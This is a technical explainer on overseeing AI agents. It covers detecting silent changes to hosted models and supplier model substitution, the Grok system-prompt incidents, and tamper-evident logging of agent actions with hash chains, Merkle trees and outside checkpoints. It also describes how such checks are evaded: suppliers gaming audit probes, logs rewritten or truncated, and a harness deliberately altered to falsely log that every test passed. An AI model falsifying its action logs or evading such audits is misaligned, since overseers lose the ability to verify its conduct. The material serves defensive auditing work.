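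Hourly checks with B3IT would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, while the closest text-only alternative cost $67 for similar accuracy. Over 23 days, B3IT detected lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another with twice as many parameters. Customers who read the changelog would have known, but their software could have kept requesting the old name.

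An honest supplier's choice of settings can also cause false alarms. This matters most when checking resellers, which may secretly replace an expensive model with a cheaper one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this. The test asks a model to choose repeatedly from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, because different models tend to favour different options. It then compares the choices with those from a trusted source of the model the reseller claims to serve. An audit takes 250 requests and cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models priced in the paper. But changing the settings sometimes made the test report a mismatch when the model was the same.

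*API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish a change in settings from the use of a cheaper model for some requests. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how improbable each of the supplier's answers is under that copy. A change in settings tends to shift this measure for all the answers, so the test adjusts for any shift across the whole batch. If the supplier is sending some requests to a cheaper model, a few answers will still stand out after the adjustment.

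API-TAIL raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on any of 26 honest endpoints. At the highest rate, a firm that audited monthly would expect nearly one false alarm a year. When a substitute model answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments, but in one it never did. Two older tests detected nothing when the researchers adjusted them to allow for the same range of honest settings. API-TAIL works only when the auditor has access to the model's weights.

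A supplier that recognised any of these test prompts could send them to the original model and everything else to a substitute. The firm should also check its contract before running tests, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine suppliers had terms that prohibited benchmarking or could be read as restricting it.

### The changes to Grok's instructions

Some silent changes come from inside the supplier. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. xAI blamed two on employees acting without authorisation and one on a bad update.

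In February, someone instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without going through the company's review process. It promised to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, to set up round-the-clock monitoring and to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

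Publishing the prompts lets outsiders read them and see when the published text changes, but it doesn't prove that Grok is using that text. An employee who bypassed the review process could change the running prompt without changing the public copy. The third incident, in which Grok posted antisemitic messages, happened in July, after xAI started publishing its prompts.

Tests of xAI's API might not have revealed these changes either, because a chatbot's instructions can differ from the API's. Users noticed the May change because the replies were so strange. They would have been much less likely to notice an instruction that slightly changed which sources Grok used.

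The accounting firm can protect its own agent more easily by setting the harness not to start if the system prompt's hash doesn't match the manifest. Someone who controls the harness could remove this check, so the firm should require two people to approve changes to the harness.

### A change procedure

The accounting firm could handle updates in five steps.

1. **Pin.** Turn off automatic updates. Pin each tool's definition and code, the harness, and the libraries they rely on. For remote tools, record the approved internet address. For the model, request a fixed version if the supplier offers one.
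2. **Compare.** Check the hashes at startup and whenever a server announces a change to its tools. Test the model and any remote tools on a schedule, because their behaviour can change without affecting any hash the firm holds.
3. **Re-approve.** Block a changed component until an authorised person has reviewed the differences. The request should show what has changed, such as a new "bcc" field, because "a new version is available" gives Osei nothing to judge.
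4. **Record.** Issue a new version of the manifest and log the change. Keep the old manifests so that an auditor can find the one in force on any date.
5. **Retest.** Run the new version in a copy of the firm's setup before it handles clients' files. Concentrate on what changed, but repeat the earlier tests too, and save the answers as the reference for later probes.

The log entry for an update to the mail tool might look like this:

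```json
{
  "time": "2026-11-03T10:12:40Z",
  "event": "component_change",
  "agent": "office-agent",
  "manifest": {"from": "3.3", "to": "3.4"},
  "component": "send_email",
  "definition_sha256": {"from": "91fa...3e", "to": "a47c...09"},
  "code_sha256": {"from": "c05d...b8", "to": "e812...5d"},
  "difference": "new optional argument: bcc",
  "decision": "approved with bcc blocked",
  "approved_by": "j.osei",
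  "retest": {"result": "passed", "report": "t-0088"}
}
```

The firm should also log refused updates and alarms from the model tests. Otherwise, an auditor couldn't tell whether the firm had investigated an alarm or ignored it.

The amount of retesting can depend on the change. Abraham and Bucknall suggest that suppliers should repeat their full safety evaluation after a large change in a model's abilities or in what it refuses to do. Under their proposal, a smaller measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a new component, such as a filter or system prompt, would require disclosure within a fixed period. They offer their numerical thresholds only as illustrations.

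The firm usually can't reverse a change to a supplier's model. If a test indicates a possible change, the firm can repeat the test to rule out chance, ask the supplier what happened and rerun its own checks on the agent. Until it has an explanation, the firm could let the agent draft emails but not send them.

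## Making later changes to a log detectable

If the accounting firm follows this procedure, its log will contain every update and alarm as well as the agent's actions. A client may dispute one of those actions months later, after several people have had the chance to alter the file. The firm can protect the log in layers, each of which exposes changes the others miss.

### Plain files and append-only storage

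An ordinary log is a text file that an administrator can edit without leaving a trace in the file. Append-only storage blocks such edits, and some hardware does so physically. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey list writable CDs, write-once disks and paper printouts, and mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. Many commercial "write-once" products are ordinary disks with software that blocks edits, which an insider with full access to the machine may be able to bypass. An auditor who receives only a copy of the log also can't tell whether the original storage blocked edits.

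If the firm has a fast, reliable connection to a machine that everyone trusts, it can send each entry there as the harness writes it. Schneier and Kelsey designed their method for cases where no such connection exists. They point out that cryptographic methods can make the deletion of entries detectable but cannot prevent it.

### Chaining the entries

In a hash chain, the logging software stores a value with each entry, here called a link, that depends on the entry and on everything before it:

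`new link = H(previous link || entry)`

A security chip combines start-up measurements by the same rule, so the toy hash function from that example (the remainder after division by 97) also works here. Suppose the agent opens a client's statement (23), emails it (58) and saves a note (31). The chain starts at 00. Joining 00 and 23 gives 0023, which leaves a remainder of 23. Joining 23 and 58 gives 2358, which leaves 30, and joining 30 and 31 gives 3031, which leaves 24.

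A checker recomputes the links from the entries and compares them with the stored ones:

| What happened to the log | Stored links | Recomputed links | Does the check fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23, 30, 24 | 23, 30, 24 | No |
| Someone changed the email's recipient (58 became 64) | 23, 30, 24 | 23, 36, 42 | Yes |
| Someone deleted the email | 23, 24 | 23, 03 | Yes |
| Someone swapped the email and the note | 23, 24, 30 | 23, 03, 67 | Yes |
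| Someone deleted the note, which was the last entry | 23, 30 | 23, 30 | No |
| Someone changed the recipient and recomputed every later link | 23, 36, 42 | 23, 36, 42 | No |

The last row shows the main weakness of a chain that only its writer holds. Anyone can run the hash function, and an ordinary computer can recompute a million links in seconds. Such a chain exposes accidental damage and clumsy edits, but it can't be relied on to reveal careful changes by the firm that keeps it.

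### Signatures and changing keys

The firm can have the harness sign each link, so that someone without the private key could recompute the chain but not the signatures. But the logging machine needs the key to sign new entries, so an intruder who takes over the machine can use the key to sign a rewritten log.

In the late 1990s, researchers proposed replacing the key after every entry. Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, developed this idea in a paper whose first version dates from 1998, and Schneier and Kelsey published a similar design, with a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, in 1999. In their design, the logging machine and a trusted machine begin with the same secret key. For each entry, the logging machine takes three steps:

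1. It adds the entry to the chain and computes the new link.
2. It uses the current key to compute a tag for that link. The tag is a message authentication code, a short value that only someone with the key can compute or check.
3. It hashes the key to get the next one, then erases the old key.

An intruder who arrives after entry 500 will find the key for entry 501 and can calculate all the later ones. But nobody can run a sound hash function backwards, so the intruder can't recover the key for entry 500 or forge its tag. This property, called forward security, depends on the logging machine erasing old keys, and a forgotten copy in a backup would defeat it. The trusted machine still has the first key, from which it can calculate the rest and check every entry.

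Anyone who can check these tags can also forge them, because both tasks use the same key. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) separates the two tasks with public-key cryptography, so the accounting firm's client could check the log without being able to write false entries.

Changing keys protects the log from an intruder better than from its owner. If the firm generated the first key on its own server, it could have kept a copy, which it could use to rewrite the whole log with valid tags. An auditor should ask who created the first key and who has had access to it.

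### When the end of the log is missing

An intruder often has most reason to delete the latest entries, which may record the break-in. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, call this deletion a truncation attack and point out that Schneier and Kelsey's design doesn't reveal it while the log is still open. Every remaining link and tag is genuine, so the check succeeds. The checker can detect the loss only by knowing how many entries there should be.

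A closing entry helps an auditor detect whether someone has removed the end of a finished log. An intruder who cuts the log short can't add a valid closing entry at the earlier point, because the key for that position no longer exists. The accounting firm's harness could write a closing entry at the end of each run. If a run's log stopped at step 17 without one, the auditor would know that either the run had crashed or somebody had removed the rest.

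Ma and Tsudik propose keeping one combined tag for the whole log. The logging machine folds each new entry's tag into the combined one and erases the individual tag. If an intruder then removes the last ten entries, the combined tag no longer matches the log, and the intruder can't work out the earlier combined tag that would match. But a checker has to process the whole log to verify one entry, and a failed check doesn't show which entry changed.

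They also describe a case where a quick check gives the wrong answer. Suppose the trusted machine last received the log at entry 100, an intruder took over at entry 150, and an auditor checks a copy at entry 200. If the auditor has the trusted machine confirm only the final tag, the check will succeed even if the intruder has altered entries 101 to 149, because the intruder had the keys from entry 150 onwards. Checking every tag would expose the altered entries. An auditor who hears that a log "verified" should ask whether the check covered every tag or only the final one.

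### Merkle trees

A hash chain is inconvenient for checking a single email because a client must process every link between that email and a trusted value, which could mean millions of entries.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) proposed a log built on a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. Here is a tree of eight entries, using the toy hash function, with the three entries from the chain first.

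```
                    84
             /              \
          69                  71
        /    \              /    \
      30      76          91      89
     /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
   23   58  31  80     14   49  40  66
   e1   e2  e3  e4     e5   e6  e7  e8
```

The numbers in the bottom row are the hashes of the entries. Hashing 23 and 58 together gives 30, hashing 31 and 80 together gives 76, and so on up to the root, 84. A change to any entry would change the root.

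Suppose a client already has the root, 84, and wants to confirm that entry 3 is in the log. The firm sends the entry and three other hashes: 80, 30 and 71. The client hashes the entry to get 31, and then calculates:

- 31 and 80 give 76
- 30 and 76 give 69
- 69 and 71 give 84

The result matches the root, so the entry is in the log. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, 2012) calls this list of extra hashes an audit path. The client doesn't need to see the other entries, which may concern other clients.

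The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree below the root, and each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty levels hold 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for a log of about a million entries takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a 3 KB proof, where a traditional hash chain might have required 800 MB. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 with the signing done elsewhere.

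A Merkle tree also makes it easy to check that a log has only grown. Suppose the client saved the root, 69, when the log had four entries. The firm can now send the single hash 71. The client can calculate that 69 and 71 give the current root, 84, so the first four entries must be the same as before. If the client had saved the root after three entries, the proof would have needed four hashes.

But the firm could still change an entry, rebuild the tree and give a new client the new root. All its proofs would work, because a proof shows only that an entry matches the root the client was given.

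### Checkpoints held by someone else

A checkpoint gives another party a short summary of the log at one moment. The accounting firm could send its client something like this, with the firm's signature:

```json
{
  "log": "office-agent",
  "entries": 48210,
  "root_sha256": "3fa9...b7",
  "previous_root_sha256": "e11c...08",
  "time": "2026-10-14T10:00:00Z"
}
```

Once the client has this, the firm can't change any of the first 48,210 entries without detection, because the altered log would have a different root. The client can also detect truncation from the count. In the three-entry chain, a client who had saved "3 entries, link 24" would detect both changes that the ordinary check missed, because one altered log ends in 42 and the other has only two entries.

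The client can store years of checkpoints in little space and learns nothing from them about the firm's other clients. But a checkpoint is useful only if the firm can't change the stored copy or persuade its holder to change it, which rules out a backup account run by the firm's own administrator.

Schneier and Kelsey suggested that machines could hold checkpoints for each other. One machine sends its latest link to a second, which records the link in its own log. To hide a change to earlier entries in the first log, the firm would have to get the second machine's log changed as well, and that machine may have exchanged links with many others.

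Before signing a new checkpoint, a witness requires proof that the log still contains everything covered by the last one. If the firm has rewritten an old entry, no such proof exists and the witness won't sign. The witness needs to keep only the latest checkpoint. It never has to read the entries, so its signature isn't evidence that they are true.

### Different histories for different readers

The firm could also keep two versions of the log. It might show the client a version in which Osei approved an email and show an auditor one in which nobody did. Each version could have a valid chain, valid signatures and its own checkpoints, so neither reader could detect the problem alone.

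Readers can compare checkpoints to detect whether a firm has shown them different histories. If two checkpoints cover the same number of entries but have different roots, the firm has produced two histories. If one checkpoint covers more entries, readers can ask for proof that its log extends the shorter one. If the firm signed both checkpoints, readers can also show the conflict to a third party.

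Crosby and Wallach treat this comparison as part of the design. They assume that the party keeping the log may be entirely dishonest, so its checkpoints must reach several auditors, at least one of them honest. The auditors can pass checkpoints to one another, or the firm can publish each one where everybody sees the same copy. Someone has to check each checkpoint, though not every auditor does. If the firm knows that nobody will examine a particular entry or checkpoint, the log isn't tamper-evident at that point, whatever its format.

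The table shows what each layer adds. "Rewritten by the firm" means that the firm controls the logging machine and all its keys.

| Protection | Edited, deleted or reordered entries | Missing final entries | Log rewritten by the firm | Two versions for two readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain file | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Append-only storage | Prevented, unless someone can override it | Prevented, unless someone can override it | Prevented only if the firm doesn't control the storage | Not detected |
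| Hash chain | Detected, unless someone recomputed the links | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Signed links | Detected, unless someone had the key | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Key replaced after each entry | Detected for entries written before a break-in | Detected with a combined tag or a closing entry | Not detected | Not detected |
| Merkle tree | As for a hash chain, but with short proofs | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
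| Outside checkpoint | Detected up to the checkpoint | Detected up to the checkpoint | Detected up to the checkpoint | Detected if the readers compare checkpoints |

### Certificate Transparency

The largest system of this kind protects websites. When a browser opens a secure site, it checks a certificate that links the site's name to a public key. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and browsers accept certificates from many such companies. In 2011, intruders broke into one authority, DigiNotar, and issued false certificates. A site's owner had no reliable way to find out about such a certificate.

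Google engineers responded by proposing public logs of certificates. The specification, IETF's *Certificate Transparency*, appeared in June 2013. The process has four main steps:

1. An authority submits a certificate to a log. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a set time, currently up to 24 hours.
2. The operator adds the certificate to a Merkle tree and signs the new root, together with the size of the tree. This is called a signed tree head and serves as the log's checkpoint.
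3. Browsers check that a certificate comes with signed timestamps. According to a later IETF draft, browser makers' policies often require two or more.
4. Outside parties check that each log only grows, and site owners search the logs for certificates they didn't request.

A dishonest operator could sign a timestamp as a promise to add a certificate and never add it, but the timestamp would be evidence of the broken promise. Laurie also notes that people can compare roots and consistency proofs to detect an operator showing them different versions of the log. Both safeguards require someone to check the log.

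Certificate authorities have a strong incentive to use the logs because major browsers, including Chrome, Safari and Firefox, reject certificates without the required timestamps. An agent's operator usually has no similar incentive to log its actions, since a mail server will deliver an email whether or not the harness has logged it. The accounting firm also can't publish its clients' correspondence, but it could publish only the roots, which would let outsiders detect rewriting without revealing the entries.

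### Whom the checker has to trust

The firm could send its checkpoints to a timestamping service, a transparency log or a blockchain. These options differ mainly in whom a checker has to trust.

A timestamping service signs a hash together with the current time. The checker has to trust the service's clock and key, since a dishonest service could sign a false date. Some services limit this risk by chaining their timestamps and regularly publishing a summary somewhere hard to change, such as a printed newspaper. A backdated timestamp would then conflict with the published summary.

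A transparency log, such as one for certificates, provides proofs that it contains a given entry and that no earlier entries have been changed or removed. A checker can verify these proofs without trusting the operator, but needs witnesses or other readers to rule out the possibility that the operator is showing someone else a different version of the log.

A public blockchain is a ledger maintained by many computers that don't all belong to one organisation. Once a checkpoint is well established there, the firm can't change it and anyone can read it. The checker relies on the network to keep running and not to reverse old entries.

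Bindschaedler and colleagues compare these options for two organisations in a dispute:

| Where the checkpoint goes | Whom or what the checker trusts | What the parties must agree on beforehand | Does it survive if the log's owner fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | The log's owner | – | No |
| A signed summary sent to the other party | The signing key | Whose key counts | Yes, if delivered |
| Timestamping service | The service | Which service | Yes, if copied elsewhere |
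| Transparency log | The log's operator | Which log | Yes, if copied elsewhere |
| Public blockchain | The network's continued operation | No trusted intermediary | The checkpoint does |

They conclude that a blockchain is the only one of these options that doesn't require the parties to choose a trusted intermediary in advance. But the checker still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the firm before a dispute begins, because the firm might otherwise have several to choose from. The checker also needs the log entries and their proofs, which aren't on the blockchain. If the firm has lost them, the checkpoint shows only that a log once existed.

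A firm and a client who already know each other can probably agree on a witness more easily. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler in that case, and that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits. They didn't test any of these alternatives against their blockchain system.

### The Agent Flight Recorder's design and cost

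The Agent Flight Recorder, released in September 2026, combines most of these layers. For each tool call, it writes a small record containing a sequence number, a hash of the event's content and the hash of the previous record. It keeps the content separately and can encrypt it. After every 100 events, it builds a Merkle tree and links the tree's root to the previous batch:

`batch root = H(Merkle root || previous batch root)`

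It then puts the 32-byte batch root on a public blockchain, along with a pointer to the previous root. If someone deletes a whole batch, the next batch's pointer won't match.

Each event can have its own encryption key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand needs only three keys. But the software derives these keys from a key for the whole batch, and anyone who obtains the batch key, for instance through a subpoena, can read every event in the batch.

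Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the time and storage their system needs on one computer, using synthetic workloads of up to 10,000 tool calls. The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Plain logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes in the same test, so the system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes, although the researchers describe the full totals as the added amounts. Roughly one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because it completed a batch and the software had to sign a blockchain transaction. A live system could submit that transaction in the background.

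They estimate that 100,000 events would cost $2.30 in fees on a low-cost blockchain network built on top of Ethereum. They measured the computation that 100 transactions required on a test network, then multiplied it by an assumed fee and currency price. Using Ethereum directly would cost $6,885 under their assumptions.

To test detection, they altered a 10,000-event log at ten positions, including the last two:

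| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | With Merkle batches | With blockchain checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed edits and deletions of the last event because no later record contained its hash. The Merkle batches caught those changes because the software had saved the hashes when it closed the batch.

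The hash chain could have scored 90% only if the simulated attacker left the later hashes unchanged. Someone who controlled the recorder could recompute the chain and the Merkle trees, and only a checkpoint outside their control would expose the change. So these percentages don't mean that a hash chain would catch nine out of ten skilled attackers.

Completeness isn't one of the system's goals. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves neither a gap in the sequence numbers nor a broken link. The paper suggests using attested hardware to run the software that passes on tool calls, which would make bypassing harder, but leaves this to future work.

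### How long new entries stay exposed

A checkpoint doesn't protect entries written after it. The longest time an entry can wait for protection is roughly:

`entries per checkpoint × average time between entries + delivery time`

The office described earlier ran fifty agent sessions a day and produced about two thousand actions, or one every 14.4 seconds over an eight-hour day. The table compares this office with the faster agent that Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, and it ignores delivery time. The fees are their projections for the low-cost network.

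| Entries per checkpoint | Exposure at one action per second | Exposure at the office's rate | Fee per 100,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 2.4 minutes | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 24 minutes | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | 4 hours | $0.23 |

With 100 entries per checkpoint, the office would send twenty checkpoints a day and pay about five cents. But agents don't work at a steady rate. If the office closed with 60 entries waiting, those entries would stay unprotected until the agents performed 40 more actions the next morning. The firm should therefore also set a time limit. For example, it could send a checkpoint every 100 entries or every ten minutes, whichever comes first.

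A firm that wanted to rewrite recent entries could also delay a checkpoint and blame a network fault. The party receiving the checkpoints should know when to expect them, record when each one arrives, and raise an alarm if one is late. For this to work, the firm has to keep sending checkpoints even when the log hasn't grown, as may happen at night.

Replacing the key after each entry partly protects the entries written since the last checkpoint. An intruder who arrived eight minutes after that checkpoint couldn't forge the entries from those eight minutes but could still delete them. The firm itself could rewrite those entries if it had kept the first key.

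### Entries lost under heavy load

Protecting a log can also slow it down so much that entries are lost. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) studied this problem in Linux logs. These are much more detailed than an agent's log because they record individual requests from programs to the operating system, such as a request to open a file. A busy server can produce huge numbers of these requests.

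Some systems queue these entries before protecting them, which gives an intruder who has just gained administrator rights a short time to alter entries about the break-in. Nitro, which Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues built, computes a tag for each entry immediately, inside the operating system, and then replaces the key. Each processor core has its own key and combined tag, so the cores don't have to wait for one another.

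Nitro also saves encrypted copies of the combined tag from time to time. If a later check fails, the checker can compare the saved tags with recomputed ones and find the last point at which they match. The log is intact up to that point. Without the encryption, an intruder could read an old tag, cut the log back to the point where it was saved, and present the old tag as the latest.

Nitro's developers ran seven stress tests, including a simulated mail server, and measured how much of the log data each system lost:

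| System | Designed to reveal tampering? | Log data lost |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit with tags added | Yes | 10% to 52% |
| eAudit | No | 0% to 5% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% to 2.2% |

QuickLog2, an earlier system, lost at least 90% of entries in six of the seven tests. The developers attribute this largely to the standard Linux logging software it builds on, which discards entries when overloaded. QuickLog2 was the only earlier tamper-evident system in this comparison, so the figures don't show how others would have performed. Adding tags to eAudit, a fast logger that isn't tamper-evident, also caused heavy losses. Nitro avoided most such losses because its developers designed the logging and the cryptography together.

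Nitro also used less processor time. QuickLog2's logging added 16% to 895% to the time that the benchmark programs needed on their own. The developers report a 10- to 25-fold improvement with Nitro in the stress tests, and 2- to 10-fold with ordinary programs such as a web browser. They chose the stress tests to push the systems to their limits, so ordinary use would cause fewer losses.

The accounting firm's agent acts at most once every few seconds, so its own log is unlikely to lose entries to overload. An agent that runs code could generate far more operating-system entries. If the logger drops an entry before computing its tag, the rest of the log will still verify, but if it drops the entry afterwards, the check may fail even though nobody tampered with the log. The firm should have the logger count dropped entries and include the count in each checkpoint, so an auditor can tell overload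 from tampering.

A variant called Nitro-R removes near-duplicate entries before computing tags, so an auditor who sees one file access in its log can't conclude that there was only one. Nitro-R cut redundant entries by about 88% in the stress tests and 50% with ordinary programs. The developers recommend the original version for financial systems and others that need a fuller record.

### After someone takes over the machine

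None of these methods can make a compromised machine write true entries. Schneier and Kelsey explain that once an attacker controls the machine, it will log whatever the attacker wants. Kelsey later wrote in a mailing-list message, quoted by Travis H. (2006) in *Interesting bit of a quote*, that cryptographic logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written."

An auditor therefore needs to estimate when the attacker took control, using evidence from outside the machine where possible. Suppose the client received a checkpoint at 14:10 and network records show a break-in at 14:20. The auditor can detect any later change to entries covered by the 14:10 checkpoint. If the machine replaced and erased its keys properly, the auditor can also detect edits to entries from the next ten minutes, although some may be missing from the end. An entry the machine was still writing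 at 14:20 is not protected, because the machine may not have erased its key yet. The attacker could have made up anything logged after that, even if every link and tag is valid.

If the accounting firm itself is the suspect, there may be no break-in to put a time on. The checkpoint then shows what the firm's log contained at 14:10, including any false entries the firm had already written.

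## Finding events the log never recorded

Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints provide evidence that a log hasn't been altered, but not that it recorded every event. If the accounting firm's agent emails a client's accounts to a stranger and the harness doesn't record it, the log will still pass all these checks.

### A valid chain with an event missing

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. A control service allows a refund of $450, and the agent pays it. Moments later, the database that stores the service's decisions crashes and loses its last few seconds of data. After a restart, the hash chain is shorter but still verifies. An auditor who looks up who authorised the refund will find no record of the decision and no sign that one is missing.

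Shaw reproduced this kind of loss in a test. The control service wrote its decisions to a hash-chained database, and the program requesting them kept its own list of the decisions it received. Shaw set the database to confirm each decision before saving it to disk, then killed the database in five runs. Each run lost at least one decision that the program had already received, and seven were lost in total. The hash chain verified every time, so the loss showed only when the database was compared with the program's list. A checkpoint every ten minutes would probably not have helped, because the service had sent all seven decisions within a tenth of a second of the crash.

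An auditor could instead list the tools each task requires and check the log itself for missing calls. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for financial agents, tested this on 48 runs of simple account-reconciliation tasks. The researchers deleted every tool call from copies of the logs. The check flagged 24 of the 48 copies and missed the rest because their tool calls had been optional. Comparing the copies with a second record, made as each tool finished, flagged all 48. But the same process produced both records, so one fault could have damaged both.

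### Why the log alone can't support a claim

The proof that Zhao and colleagues give for this limit depends on four premises about the records:

- The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own log and may sign it. It can leave out an action.
- The audited party never logs an action that it didn't take.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records everything that passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge this record.
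- If an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave that approval.

The proof compares two "worlds", each a possible history of the period together with the records it would leave. In the table, the agent sends emails A and B with approval in both worlds. In world 2 it also sends email C without approval, and the harness doesn't log it.

| | World 1 | World 2 |
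|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | A, B | A, B, C |
| Agent's log | A, B | A, B |
| Independent log of approvals | A, B | A, B |
| Gateway's log | A, B | A, B, C |
| "Every email had approval" | True | False |

A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. A sound rule that uses only the agent's log must return "undecidable" here, because the log is the same whether the claim is true or false. The same is true of any log that appears to support the claim, since the agent could always have also sent an unapproved email that the harness didn't record.

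So a sound rule that uses only the audited party's log can never return "supported". Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of that log don't change this, because they cover the same entries in both worlds.

The auditor can tell the two worlds apart using the gateway's log, which records that email C went out. That log doesn't record whether anyone approved C, so to contradict the claim, the auditor also needs a complete log of approvals with no entry for C.

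### Testing the premises

A harness can omit an action because of a crash, a design decision or a programming error, so the argument's first premise doesn't require dishonesty.

The second premise is less realistic, since a harness can also log events that never happened. Dropping it gives the auditor more possible histories to rule out, so the log is no more conclusive. It also weakens some findings against the audited party. If the only evidence of an unapproved email is an entry in the agent's own log, that entry might be false.

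The third premise, that the independent writer is accurate, needs testing in every deployment. Shaw cites a gateway for language models whose first audit queue silently lost data in real use. Open Policy Agent, a program that checks requests against an organisation's rules, holds its decision logs in memory before uploading them and discards the oldest entries if space runs out. If the accounting firm's gateway worked this way, its log and the agent's log could agree even though both were missing the same email.

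A control service can avoid this by saving each decision to disk before returning it, and returning an error if the save fails. Shaw tested this design in 70 runs, 65 of them with faults such as crashes, network failures and full disks. The service received 155,946 requests and returned 125,112 decisions, and every decision it returned was in the record exactly once. The runs used one laptop, accidental faults and an honest operator, so they don't show what a dishonest operator could do.

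The record also contained decisions that may never have led to an action. In 287 cases the service recorded a decision but the program received no answer. Another 4,548 answers took more than two seconds to arrive, by which time Shaw's client software would have stopped waiting. An entry is therefore good evidence that the service made a decision, but not that the agent acted on it.

The fourth premise fails if someone steals a password or several people share an account. The approval log would then record the correct account but be misleading about who used it.

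### What agent harnesses record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Thirteen had no append-only log. The other three had one, but the harness wrote it. One of these three also had a checksum, which the harness computed.

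A language model made these judgements and had to quote the relevant lines of code. A model from another company reached the same judgement on fifteen of the sixteen and a slightly more favorable one on the last. People checked some of the audit's other findings but not this one. The audit excluded products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

The researchers then tested whether a hash chain would expose a harness that wrote false entries from the start. They added a chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and modified aider to falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a sentence the model had not produced, stating that every test had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

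SWE-agent, another coding agent, lost information without being modified. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the model requested 412 tool calls, and 37 of them (9%), spread across 19 runs, were missing from the logs. Of these, 21 were missing because SWE-agent accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several together, SWE-agent rejected them and prompted the model to send one, but saved neither the model's message nor the rejection. Another 14 included an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept, and the researchers couldn't explain the remaining two.

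SWE-agent didn't carry out the calls it refused, so their absence from the log may not matter to someone checking which files changed, but it would matter to an auditor checking whether the agent had tried something forbidden.

Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered logs with a record kept outside the harness and found 33 with an omission or mislabelled entry that would mislead a reader. SWE-agent had written 31 of these, and such errors were uncommon in the other harnesses. Nothing in these 33 logs indicated that they contained errors.

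### Whether a careful reader would notice

The logs came from five harnesses and fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from real software incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard collection of software faults. Each harness attempted each task twice, for up to seven minutes each time. The researchers ran all five harnesses with Claude Sonnet 5 (140 runs) and again with DeepSeek V4 Pro (140 runs), and three of them with GPT-5.5 (84 runs).

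Three language models then read logs from the Claude runs, along with the output of the failing test and the final code changes. They identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code.

The models were worse at judging their evidence. Each had to quote the passages behind its answers and mark which ones rested on more than the agent's own statements. Claude marked 87% of its quotations this way, but a fixed rule based on who wrote each passage marked only 69%. The gap was much larger for Gemini 3.1 Pro (96% against 41%) and DeepSeek (94% against 48%). Even the rule was lenient, because it counted tool output that the harness had written into the log.

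To test whether readers could detect tampering, the researchers copied 115 logs and removed, changed or added one entry in each copy. They refined their method until Claude, shown the original and the altered copy side by side, could no longer reliably tell which was which. The readers then judged one copy at a time. Twenty people did the same, with three judging each copy and the majority deciding.

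| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Clean copies called altered | Copies with a removed entry called altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% |
| People | 37% | 10% | 35% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but largely because it flagged so many logs. If ten of an auditor's 100 logs were altered, Gemini would, at these rates, flag eight or nine of them along with about 38 clean ones. Claude would flag about five altered logs and five clean ones. DeepSeek flagged logs with a removed entry about as often as it flagged clean logs, so it was almost no help in detecting omissions.

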